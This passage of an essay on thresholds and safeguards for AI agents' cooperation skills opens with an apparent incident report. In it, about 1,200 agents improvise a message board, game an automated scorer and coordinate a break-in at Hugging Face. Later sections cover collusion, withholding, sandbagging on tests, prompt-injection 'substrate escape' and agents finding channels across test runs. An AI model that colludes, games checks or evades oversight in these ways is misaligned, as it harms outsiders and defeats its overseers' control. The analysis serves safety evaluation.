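OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a message board that one agent had improvised. Between 8 and 13 July, they used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to join the attack. METR estimates that roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

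Many of the agents' exercises were impossible to solve as intended, so the agents shared the goal of getting the automated scorer to pass them anyway. Many agents hoped Hugging Face had information about how the scorer worked, and METR concludes that this was the main reason for the attack.

The agents quickly took on roles. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of another agent that had the same exercise and began assigning work to hundreds of agents. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. METR checked 30 randomly chosen agents, and nine had at some point received work traceable to that agent. During the attack itself, other agents took over as coordinators and assigned their peers to particular lines of work.

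The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. An agent could post "HOLD" to ask others to wait or "VETO" to block a proposal, and some files had a designated owner. One team handled a missing file with a procedure that would also be useful to a human maintenance crew. The file's owner had stopped posting after it disappeared. A teammate tested its own copy, looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and stood back.

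In other cases the rules failed badly. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when no one replied. Another agent's programs kept blocking its peers' work, and OpenAI reports that the agent ignored their requests to pause. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, several began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender. But only 429 messages carried a signature, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

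The group had little need to punish defectors. METR noticed no free-riding, where agents benefit from others' work without contributing any themselves. Some agents ran experiments that put their own exercise at risk so that others could learn from the result. When one agent hesitated to run an experiment it had promised, another pressed it to honour its commitment.

The same rules sometimes restrained the group. One agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, said this might be unethical, and asked the others to consent or veto. Another agent rejected the idea. Some agents declined to take part in the attack, and one wrote in its reasoning, "clearly unethical. We won't." A convention for raising objections is useful to any team, but here it stopped only one email, and the break-in continued.

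### Unusual skill, or ordinary skill with an open channel?

Some of the agents' behavior suggests real coordination skill. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. A lone agent could not have done certain experiments, because the result came only after an agent had finished its own run, when only the others were still there to receive it. The agents also invented mailboxes, file-sharing conventions and signatures within about four days, without being taught.

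However, incentives explain much of why the agents worked together, since those who coordinated were overwhelmingly the ones with no honest way to succeed. Of the 898 exercises, 198 (22%) were ones that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board.

METR also had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 25 as responding to an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not check the classifications carefully. If they are right, most of the agents probably already wanted what the group wanted, and a coordinator needs less skill to lead agents who share the group's goal than to win over agents who don't.

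Similarity may also have made coordination easier. The agents often understood messages that looked too short to make sense of. METR suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models with the same or similar exercises. Copies may come up with the same abbreviation without having to agree on it first. A test that pairs a model with copies of itself would measure this advantage along with skill, and the model might do much worse alongside agents from another company.

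OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and it believes that unauthorised communication started there and carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone. It typically began when an agent left a note, often for its own later use, and another agent found it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports a second, less severe case in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on a German message board during a web retrieval task. METR also mentions improvised boards among other companies' agents. If agents on an ordinary search task also start a message board, the ability to do so is probably widespread.

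After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the same model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. This test concerns break-ins, not coordination, but it shows how much of a model's dangerous behaviour can depend on something other than its skill.

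During the period METR examined, the agents never found a general way to trick the scorer, but they did not need one. They had worked out early on how to produce the answers, but thought the scorer would reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's version did not check how answers were obtained, so submitting them would have been enough. Hundreds of agents shared this mistaken belief and organised days of work around it. A team that divides its labour well can still fail to notice that the job is unnecessary. METR says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

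GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading because the transcripts were so long, and METR is concerned that the model may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents' activity was.

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. That rate is less remarkable than it looks, because the agents on the board were a small, self-selected minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. They had gone looking for a way around their exercise and stayed once they found other agents there.

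The most plausible reading is that fairly ordinary coordination skill had unusually large effects because so many similar agents had the same reason to cheat and a place to meet. They needed some skill, since weaker models could not have kept such projects going for days. But neither account suggests that the research model was far better at coordinating than other recent models.

Researchers could test this reading by building a contained imitation of the exercises and varying three things separately: the model, whether the exercises are solvable, and whether the agents can find a shared channel. If a stronger and a weaker model both form a swarm whenever the exercises are impossible and a channel is open, the main causes are the incentives and the channel. If only the stronger model does so, a threshold on coordination skill would have given a useful warning. The experiment would need many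 agents, because a group of ten might never produce the coordinators, volunteers and recruiters that appeared among 1,200.

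## What a high score says about safety or danger

If only the stronger of two models could organise a swarm of agents, that model would probably also be better at managing a hospital's supplies. A developer could learn from its score how much it can achieve with other agents, but very little about whether anyone else would welcome the result.

### The dual-use objection

Some of the fullest accounts of this problem come from people who want AI systems to cooperate better. Dafoe and colleagues, for example, devote a chapter to the downsides of their own research programme. Agents that cooperate well can harm people outside the group, as criminals do when reputation systems help them trade on the dark web. Agents can also use skills learned for cooperation to coerce others. An agent that understands a partner's needs may also know the partner's vulnerabilities, and one that has learned to send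 messages that others trust can use that skill to deceive them.

Coercion is often part of beneficial cooperation, so it is hard to train or test the two separately. A contract works because each party accepts a punishment for breaking it, and parents physically stop small children from running into the road. Dafoe and colleagues add that rivalry between groups has driven much of the cooperation within them. Training teams of agents against each other might therefore teach teamwork well, but the agents would probably also learn to compete and coerce.

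*Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, gives the ability to punish others as another example. Social norms survive only if someone penalises those who break them, so this ability can be useful in an AI agent even though it sounds undesirable. The foundation regards essentially every ability that gives an agent influence over others as dual-use. It also sees no clear-cut technical distinction between cooperation and collusion, so a tester may not be able to tell which is happening by reading the agents' messages more closely.

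Measuring tendencies instead of skills would not fully solve this. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* points out that a tendency such as punitiveness can support cooperation in one setting and contribute to conflict in another.

A critic of thresholds can argue that if the same skill serves good and bad ends, highly skilled agents will include both helpful and harmful ones. A high score would then be evidence of neither safety nor danger, and a safeguard that depends on the score would be arbitrary.

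### What a developer learns from a score

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis in the light of new evidence, so it can show when the critic is right:

P(harmful | high score) = P(high score | harmful) × P(harmful) ÷ P(high score)

The vertical bar means "given". All the numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

A high score on a coordination test does not help identify harmful systems if harmless systems are just as likely to score high. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 systems would organise a lasting price cartel if they ran a shop, and that 90% of these and 90% of the other 950 score high. The high scorers then include 45 harmful systems and 855 harmless ones, so 5% of them are harmful, the same share as among all 1,000 systems.

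But a lasting cartel takes some skill. A model that cannot keep track of an agreement will not hold one together, while plenty of skilled models would never try. So suppose that 99% of the harmful systems score high, against 60% of the others. For 10,000 systems, the numbers are:

| | High score | Low score | All systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would organise a cartel | 495 | 5 | 500 |
| Would not | 5,700 | 3,800 | 9,500 |
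| Share that would | 8.0% | 0.13% | 5% |

A high score raises the probability of harm only from 5% to about 8%. A low score cuts it to about 0.1%, or roughly one system in 760. Doctors use some blood tests this way. A negative result makes a disease very unlikely, while a positive one mostly leads to more tests.

The critic is therefore right about high scores but overlooks low ones. In the fraud simulation that Liu and colleagues describe, the weaker models hardly ever completed a fraud in private. A developer would need to see this pattern to rule out a harm based on a low score.

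### When a low score is false comfort

A low score is reassuring in this example almost entirely because 99% of harmful systems are assumed to score high. That assumption would be far too optimistic for harms that need little skill. The simple pricing programs that learned to keep prices high, for instance, would fail any test of negotiation or teamwork. If only 70% of the harmful systems scored high, 150 of them would be among the 3,950 low scorers. The probability of harm after a low score would then be 3.8%, only slightly below the initial 5%. A low score could rule out a cartel that depends on persuasion and careful enforcement, but not one that forms because each seller copies the other's prices.

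A low score can also reflect a lack of willingness. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) separated willingness from ability in a task where ten copies of one model worked together for 20 rounds. Each agent started with some of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks to complete, each of which needed four pieces. A public directory showed who held what, and agents could request and send information without limit. Their instructions were to maximise the group's revenue, but an agent's own earnings depended only on the tasks it submitted, so it neither gained nor lost by sending information to others.

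Yadav and colleagues compared the models' results with the roughly 204 tasks completed by a simple program that always requested, sent and submitted whatever it could. They then ran two more versions. In one, software made all the requests, so the agents mainly had to send what others asked for. In the other, software answered all the requests, so the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their work.

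| Model | Normal version | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both did badly in the normal version, for opposite reasons. Flash shared information readily but was poor at asking for it and finishing tasks. OpenAI's o3 was almost perfect at asking and finishing but often did not send what its teammates needed. A developer who saw only the normal scores would conclude that o3 cannot coordinate, but would be wrong to rule out harm on that basis, because o3 might do much better with a different goal, such as profit for itself and a partner.

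Yadav and colleagues attribute the shortfall in the version with automated requests to agents withholding or delaying information, and they found explicit decisions to withhold in some of the agents' private reasoning. That explanation fits o3 better than o3-mini. In the normal version, o3-mini's agents sent nearly as many truthful pieces of information as their teammates requested, and the team did three times as well as with automated requests. Perhaps the number of automated requests overwhelmed them.

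Models may also behave well because they haven't noticed that behaving badly would benefit them. *Why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* warns that such cooperation can be falsely reassuring. An agent too weak to pursue its own goal consistently may look cooperative in a simple game, but its successor may not cooperate.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) provides a possible example. It tested models in a public goods game, in which players can pay into a common fund that benefits everyone. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player can gain by keeping its money while still benefiting from what the others contribute. Traditional language models almost never kept their money in this way. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did so substantially more often and ended up with lower payoffs. Someone who had tested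 only the traditional models would have expected the next generation to cooperate more than it did. However, the result doesn't show why the traditional models contributed. They may have been more inclined to be agreeable, rather than worse at understanding the game.

Low scores will also become rarer as models improve. Once every new model passes a test, the developer no longer gets an informative low score and has to make the test harder or find another one.

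### Low skill does harm of its own

Even if a low score rules out a cartel, it does not show that the agents are safe, because failures to coordinate can also cause harm. Teams of GPT-4.1-mini agents finished about 12 of a possible 204 tasks, although they all had the same aim and nothing to gain from failure. Such failures would waste money in an office, but in a hospital they could leave a patient waiting for a bed while another agent has a record of a free one.

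Hammond and colleagues describe failures with higher stakes. In the GovSim simulations, researchers had 15 models share a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution. Even the most advanced models prevented collapse in only 54% of cases. When one agent took too much, others often took more in response, which sped up the collapse. In another experiment, models controlled eight fictional countries. All five models tested showed some form of escalation, even when peaceful options were available and the starting conditions were neutral.

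Those models are now old. Hammond and colleagues also expect capable systems to have some advantages over people in a crisis, such as taking in more information and estimating their uncertainty better. In GovSim, agents got more sustainable results when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did. This suggests that at least some of the collapses came from poor reasoning, which better skills could fix.

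Later evidence supports the same conclusion for games in which cooperation benefits the player. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested models in a harmony game, where cooperating is each player's best choice whatever the other does. Reasoning models from the Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 families cooperated every time, whereas non-reasoning models did not fully understand the game. The study ran each model only once per condition, but the game is so simple that even occasional mistakes would have been concerning.

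Reasoning models' results in the harmony game and the public goods game seem to conflict. A simple explanation for both would be that better reasoners follow incentives more closely, so they cooperate when that benefits them and free-ride when that benefits them more. If so, making agents more skilled would prevent many accidents and misunderstandings but would not prevent conflicts in which each side gains by acting selfishly.

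Neither game explains o3's behaviour in the task where helping was free, because o3 had no incentive to withhold anything. Yadav and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.16 between general capability and team performance. Eight models are far too few to establish their conclusion that capability does not predict cooperation. A 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, which includes both strong negative and strong positive relationships.

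### Skill raises the stakes

A score that says nothing about whether an agent will do harm can still indicate how much harm it could do. In its course, the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that a misaligned system, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want, would be much more dangerous if it were good at influencing others. The same skill in a well-behaved system would do more good. A simple formula expresses both:

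net effect = s × [(1 − q) × B − q × L]

Let s be the agent's skill and q the chance that the skill goes to harmful use. If each unit of skill brings a benefit B when the use is good and a loss L when it is harmful, the expected net effect is s[(1 − q)B − qL]. With B = 1 and L = 9, this equals s(1 − 10q), which is positive when q is below 10% and negative when q is above it.

| Chance of harmful use | Net effect at s = 1 | Net effect at s = 3 |
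|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −1 | −3 |

Tripling the skill s triples the gain or loss but cannot turn a gain into a loss or a loss into a gain, because the break-even point, q = B ÷ (B + L), does not depend on s.

There is some evidence that q can change while the skill stays the same. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether 12 models would accept tools that let them secretly and unfairly cooperate against other players. Some agents acknowledged that the tools were unfair and took them anyway. Acceptance varied with the agent's objective and the wording of the offer, and an agent that refused a tool described as unfair might accept the same tool when the offer didn't mention unfairness. A developer therefore could not treat q as a fixed property of a model.

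How often a model cooperates depends on its partner. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, reasoning models cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% of the time with extortionate ones. Refusing to cooperate with an extortionist is usually sensible, so a low cooperation rate is not always a bad sign.

The part in brackets may be positive in practice. Dafoe and colleagues propose as a starting hypothesis that large, widely shared increases in cooperation skills tend to do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation helps the cooperators by definition, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that is often smaller. They also expect gains in cooperative skill to add up, whereas gains in coercive skill cancel out, much as two chess players who both take lessons end up evenly matched. Finally, they argue that larger cooperative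 groups seem to have done better historically than smaller parasitic or rival ones, from cells that joined into organisms to tribes that joined into states.

The cancelling-out argument is the weakest of these. It works reasonably well for coercion that only moves money from one party to another. In the threat game, however, two strong commitments gave both sides their worst result instead of cancelling out. Dafoe and colleagues recognise that the argument is weaker for destructive coercion and rely on deterrence instead, citing the restraint of leaders with nuclear weapons. Deterrence is less effective when two programs commit at the same moment, before either can see the other's commitment.

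The condition that everyone's skill rises together also matters. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) discusses theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. Children become more cooperative as this ability develops, which gives some reason to hope that models will too. But an assistant that reads people better than they read it could also win its owner better terms in a financial deal, at the expense of anyone who can't afford such an assistant. A hypothesis about widely shared skill does not cover the decision a developer faces when setting a threshold, because that decision is about one new model, which may be better than everyone else's for some time.

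The formula also treats an agent with no skill as harmless, although unskilled agents cause failures of their own. If each unit of skill also prevents failures worth 1, the part in brackets becomes 2 − 10q, and the break-even chance of harmful use rises from 10% to 20%. A developer who ignored the harm from incompetence would restrict some models worth having.

In addition, the formula lets benefits and losses grow at the same rate. On that assumption no particular level of skill is special, and a threshold only marks the point where the stakes are large enough to justify a closer look. If losses grow faster than benefits, for example with the square of s, the net effect at q = 5% becomes

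0.95s − 0.45s²

which is positive up to s = 2.1 and negative beyond it. In this case a model can become too skilled to release without safeguards even though it is no more likely than before to misuse the skill.

Bargaining gives some reason to take the second case seriously. The best models in Liang and Xu's experiment already captured nearly all of the joint gain, so further skill in that task can do little except increase one side's share. But harder negotiations, such as a trade treaty with hundreds of clauses, probably leave much more joint gain to create.

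### Cyber and biological skills are dual-use too

Developers already set thresholds for dual-use capabilities, including biological, chemical and cyber ones, so being dual-use does not rule out a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework notes that biological and chemical capabilities can unlock discoveries as well as create risks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that better models can strengthen cyber defences and also enable attacks of unprecedented speed and scale.

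Those thresholds are more specific than "skill at biology" or "skill with computers". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the threshold for High capability in biology and chemistry, which a model reaches by giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. For cybersecurity, one way to reach Critical is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, without human help. An equally specific threshold for cooperation skills would name something like keeping a cartel together among sellers who would otherwise undercut each other, whereas a threshold on general coordination skill is closer to one on knowing biology.

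Harmful requests are also easier to recognise in biology. A model can refuse to explain how to make a pathogen spread more easily, and few legitimate users will need the answer. Cybersecurity is harder because a company's security team and an attacker may both ask a model to look for flaws in the same program. The model can at least ask for evidence that the user is authorised to test it. With cooperation skills, the harm may not appear in any one message. "You take the north and I'll take the south" could come from a repair crew or a cartel. In the vending-machine tests, the agents were told to make money and formed cartels without being asked to, so there was no harmful request to refuse.

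This is a serious problem for refusals as a safeguard, but a weaker argument against a threshold. If a developer cannot stop harmful cooperation by refusing individual requests, it has a greater need for advance warning that a model requires other protections.

The effects of low skill also differ between domains. A model that knows little virology may mislead a student, but it rarely endangers anyone. Weak cyber skills do more damage, because a coding agent that cannot recognise security flaws will leave some in the software it writes. Weak cooperation skills can undo the work of a whole team. Training these skills out of a model, or cutting its agents off from each other, would bring back the wasted work and needless conflicts that the skills prevent.

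A developer does not have to remove a skill once a model crosses a threshold. Faced with a possible Critical rating for Astra, OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored its actions and reasoning, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter security rules, but it did not try to make the model worse at cybersecurity. Similar measures would leave a model's coordination skill intact, although limits on messages between agents could make it harder to use.

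The size of the possible loss probably explains more than either of these differences. If misuse of a biological capability could do 9,999 times as much harm as proper use does good, the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit once the chance of misuse exceeds 0.01%, so even an excellent record of good behaviour leaves reason for concern. The gains and losses from fixing the price of bottled water are much closer in size. The argument from biology applies to cooperation skills only when the possible harm is on a comparable scale, such as military escalation or a large group of agents working together against the people who supervise them.

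OpenAI's treatment of persuasion supports this reading. The first version of its framework had a Critical level for persuasion, and the second dropped the category. The blogger thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company dropped it because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. The company did not cite persuasion's usefulness to teachers and doctors as a reason. Thezvi finds the decision unconvincing and would have kept persuasion at least as a research category.

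### A verdict or a closer look

A score shared by thousands of harmless systems is poor grounds for calling a model dangerous. That objection is much weaker if crossing a threshold is a signal for deeper inspection, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level, though it also expected such models to help defenders find flaws before attackers do.

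In the illustrative example, 8% of the high-scoring systems would do harm. If B = 1, L = 9 and each system has one unit of skill, banning them all would do more harm than good, because it would avoid an average loss of 0.72 per system but give up an average benefit of 0.92.

Suppose that high scorers get a review instead. The review costs 0.1 per system, catches half of the harmful systems and lets all the harmless ones through. It avoids an average loss of 0.36 per high scorer, so it is well worth its cost. It would not be worth its cost for low scorers, because it would avoid a loss of less than 0.01 per system.

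A developer without a test could review every system. This would also be worthwhile, since it would avoid an average loss of about 0.22 at a cost of 0.1. The test lets the developer skip the 38% of systems that score low, but whether skipping them is worthwhile depends on how many of them are harmful. If 70% of harmful systems scored high instead of 99%, reviewing a low scorer would avoid a loss of 0.17, which is again more than the review costs. The developer would then do better to drop the test and review everything.

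## Triggers that measure more than skill, and the safeguards they would set off

Developers who review every high-scoring model spend much of their effort on harmless ones. They could target that effort better by measuring something else alongside skill, or instead of it. The table lists four options, with invented examples of when each trigger would fire.

| Trigger | What testers measure | When it might fire |
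|---|---|---|
| Skill and propensity | How well agents cooperate, and whether they still do so when an outsider bears the cost | The model captures at least 80% of a harmless gain and at least half as much of a harmful one |
| Third-party effect | Gains and losses of people outside the agreement | Outsiders lose more than the agents gain |
| Skill and affordance | Skill, and the powers the agent will have | A model with expert-level skill gets authority to sign contracts, spend over $1,000 or message more than 50 agents |
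| Agent properties | Specific traits that experiments have linked to harm | A trait passes the level at which harm becomes common |

### Skill and propensity: a paired test

A paired test gives the same agents two tasks, one harmless and one harmful, that are equally hard and offer the same joint gain. In the harmful task, the agents can get that gain only by making an outsider worse off.

In this invented example, the model under test runs one electrical firm and a fixed partner model runs the other. The firms can earn an extra 20 by repairing a power cut together or by dividing up the town. Dividing up the town costs their customers 30, and for simplicity this loss rises in proportion to the firms' gain.

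| Average result | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Joint gain in the harmless task | 18 | 18 |
| Joint gain in the harmful task | 2 | 16 |
| Harmful gain ÷ harmless gain | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Customers' loss in the harmful task | 3 | 24 |

A test of skill alone would give both models 18 out of 20. Averaging the joint gain over both tasks would be worse, because Model Y would get 17 and Model X only 10, making the model that joins cartels look like the better cooperator. The example trigger in the first table fires for Model Y but not for Model X.

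The trigger needs both measurements. A clumsy model that earns 4 in each task has a ratio of 1, the worst of the three, but costs the customers only 6. It would not meet the trigger, though its developer should expect trouble from a more skilled successor that behaves the same way.

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* already measures whether agents accept an unfair tool separately from how they coordinate and share the rewards once they have it. The wording of the offer affected whether agents accepted, so the paper recommends testing safeguards against different descriptions of the same capability. Testers of the electrical firms could call the harmful plan "collusion" in some runs and "choosing territories" in others.

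Each task should also start with fresh agents. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studies whether collusion persists after the incentive for it is gone or one partner has been replaced. In its experiments, two agents judge each other's work and can agree in advance to approve it. If collusion carries over between tasks, a model that has just completed the harmful task may behave differently in the harmless one.

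A low ratio can give false reassurance about rare behaviour. A model that colludes once in 1,000 deployments has about a 90% chance of completing 100 test runs without colluding. Testers would need about 3,000 runs without collusion to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. A good result is also a stronger reason for lighter safeguards on a model that the developer hosts than on one that anyone can download, because users can retrain a downloaded copy.

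If a skilled model deliberately underperforms on the harmless task, it will look unskilled, so testers should also try a version trained to do its best at the task. A model that recognises the harmful task as a test may behave unusually well, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias their measurements of collusion. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), suggests changing only what testers tell the model about monitoring and checking whether its behaviour changes.

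A model's score also depends on its counterpart. Model Y would look harmless if its partner always refused to divide the town. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* addresses this by pairing every model with every other in both roles, which can show which models lead their opponents into deals that leave them worse off than no deal would.

### The outsider's loss as the score

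A developer could skip the question of motive and score the third-party effect directly:

third-party effect = outsiders' total welfare with the agreement − their total welfare without it

The repair crew scores +5 and the cartel −30, even if their messages are identical. *CoopEval* acknowledges the need for a score like this, warning that the cooperation it promotes can lower collective welfare if the cooperating agents ignore everyone else.

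In a simulation, the calculation is simple because the testers set everyone's payoffs. In Nakamura and colleagues' environments, the team's reward is the sum of the agents' individual rewards, so a tester can trace a loss to the agents who bore it. In a real market, someone has to estimate what would have happened without the agreement. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after those sellers adopted pricing algorithms, but a figure like that is available only after customers have paid.

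A marketplace could react sooner by watching for synchronised price moves and suspending the sellers involved, as Reid and colleagues propose. But prices also move together when wholesale costs rise, so the marketplace would have to compare prices with costs before suspending anyone. Otherwise it would punish sellers for passing on those higher costs.

The score also depends on who counts as an outsider. If two bakeries share a delivery van and use the savings to cut prices, their customers gain and a third bakery loses business. If testers counted only the third bakery's loss, they would treat ordinary competition as harm. Testers also have to add up small losses, because a 5-cent overcharge that no customer would notice comes to $200,000 over 4 million purchases.

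A third-party score doesn't count failed attempts, which is the opposite weakness to that of a propensity score. Agents that agree to form a cartel but fail to carry it out do no damage, so they pass the test. Testers should also record the attempt, since a more capable model might succeed.

Developers should use the score as a limit on harm, not as a target to maximise. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a person who shares banking credentials with an agent and would not want it to donate to charity indiscriminately, however good its intentions. An agent rewarded for outsiders' gains might make such donations.

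### Skill and affordance

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that the capabilities of advanced AI systems depend on their context, prompts, tools and interactions with other systems. A trigger based on both skill and affordance takes this into account. For example, a developer could release a model that negotiates well as a chat assistant with few restrictions, then require safeguards when a customer lets it sign contracts or make payments.

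Some companies already limit agents' powers in this way. Reid and colleagues report that agents from the company Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set parameters. So far, humans negotiate for the suppliers.

Limits on single agents may not restrict what a group can do. For example, 5,000 copies of an agent, each with a $100 budget, can together spend $500,000 on one plan while each stays far below a $1,000 limit. The trigger should therefore count the combined powers of all agents that share an owner or can coordinate.

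Agents can also gain powers after the developer draws up the list. Reid and colleagues call one version of this "substrate escape", in which someone induces an agent to act outside the systems its operator governs. They describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection. The agent then accepted messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram.

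Agents have also found channels during testing. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) recounts the UK AI Security Institute's findings that instances of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, coordinated with agents in other test runs through public code repositories and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. A developer's list of permitted channels would probably not have included these, so testers need to find out what an agent can reach in practice.

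The trigger also makes it unclear who is responsible, because customers connect many of the tools after a model's release, often without the developer's knowledge. The developer's terms of use could require customers to report certain powers they give the model, or the developer could refuse to connect the model to payment systems without extra checks. Neither would work for a model that customers run on their own computers.

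### Properties with a tested link to outcomes

*Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in November 2025, recommends studying specific properties of agents instead of scoring their behaviour in a whole simulated conflict. One set of experiments would establish how a property affects the outcome of interactions between agents, and another would measure how much of that property a model has.

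The proposal groups the properties into five clusters:

- motivation, such as altruism or spite
- modelling oneself and others, such as judging who deserves trust
- communication and commitment, such as credibility, coerciveness and deception
- norms, such as complying with them and penalising those who break them
- strategy, such as goal-directedness and how easily others can exploit the agent

Testers could measure one property through many tasks, so the result would depend less on the wording of any one task. These tasks would also be easier to disguise than an elaborate simulation.

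Spite shows how a property could lead to a threshold. In the threat game, carrying out the threat cost the threatener 1 and the target 10, so an uncommitted threatener had no reason to do it. Now suppose the threatener values each unit the target loses at s. After a refusal, carrying out the threat is worth

−1 + 10s

to the threatener, which is positive when s is above 0.1. Above that level, the threat is credible without any commitment device, and a target who understands this will pay. Researchers could test the link by training otherwise identical agents to have different degrees of spite and recording how often their threats succeed. If success jumps near 0.1, the trigger has a level with a reason behind it.

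The level would differ in other games. If carrying out the threat reduced the threatener's payoff by 5 instead of 1, spite would matter only above 0.5. A developer would need to test a realistic range of threats and set the threshold for those that could do serious harm with the least loss to the threatener.

An agent can also have a property without using it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) measures whether negotiating agents form correct beliefs about the other side, and then whether they act on them. Suppose a bicycle seller believes that the buyer wants to collect the bicycle soon. The paper would count an earlier collection date as a concession towards what the seller believes the buyer wants, and a higher price in the same offer as a gain on the seller's own priority. A strategically rational agent does both, but an agent that only forms the belief may be no better at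 bargaining, even if it reads people very well.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) makes a similar distinction for trust. Its agents negotiate repeatedly in groups where one member secretly prefers no agreement. The paper defines a "trust-agreement gap" as how much agreement an agent loses by not making the best use of its trust. An agent might correctly identify this saboteur and still keep making offers to win it over. A threshold on the ability to judge trustworthiness would then trigger safeguards for an agent whose judgement has no effect on the outcome.

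Properties of individual agents may not predict what a group will do. Anderson gives the example of GTG-1002, a hacking group that used Claude to break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. Testing whether each agent refuses obvious espionage would not have revealed this risk. Under the agent-properties proposal, simulations are still useful for checking whether agents with known properties interact as predicted, and earlier results might become obsolete if researchers have neglected or badly defined an important property.

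### Advancing the helpful abilities first

Once researchers know what an ability does, they can also decide whether to improve it. The Cooperative AI Foundation aims for "differential progress", in which abilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of settings advance faster than dual-use abilities. The foundation's online course compares this to fast cars and seat belts. More people die if fast cars arrive long before seat belts than if the two arrive together.

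In a seminar abstract in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022), Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argue that the foundation should concentrate on skills that robustly improve social welfare. They say that checking whether it does so requires a rigorous definition and measure of cooperative intelligence, and they describe their own work on one as early-stage.

One possible measure would compare total welfare with and without an ability across many games, including outsiders' welfare. Conditional commitment raises the total from 2 to 6 in the prisoner's dilemma. In the threat game, it leaves the total at 0 if only the threatener can commit and lowers it to −11 if both sides commit at once. Safe Pareto improvements score better. In the desert dispute, they turn a loss of 6 from war into a total gain of 2, and change nothing if there would have been no war.

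Dafoe and colleagues raise the usual objection when discussing cooperation and coercion: few abilities are only helpful or only harmful. Even the ability to verify commitments can both prevent conflict and help a threat succeed.

Because of this objection, researchers can't list perfectly safe abilities, but differential progress only requires them to rank abilities. They can reasonably prefer an ability that raises welfare in nine games out of ten to one that does so in six, provided the tenth game isn't something as serious as a war. Choosing and weighting the games is the hard part, and according to the foundation's course, it is not yet clear what differential progress would mean for cooperative AI. For now, the course's advice is that researchers consider the risks whenever they choose a project or publish a result, and consult safety-minded colleagues if in doubt.

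### Safeguards for each skill

The appropriate safeguard depends on which skill set off the trigger.

| Skill | Harm to prevent | Safeguard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Ruinous or exploitative deals | Human approval of binding agreements, spending limits | Delay and missed deals |
| Commitment | Credible threats, incompatible demands | Human approval of irreversible commitments, cancellation periods | Weaker promises |
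| Coordination | Collusion | Logged channels, limits on who can message whom | Slower teamwork, less privacy |
| All three | Harm that appears only when agents interact | Joint testing before deployment | Many combinations to test |

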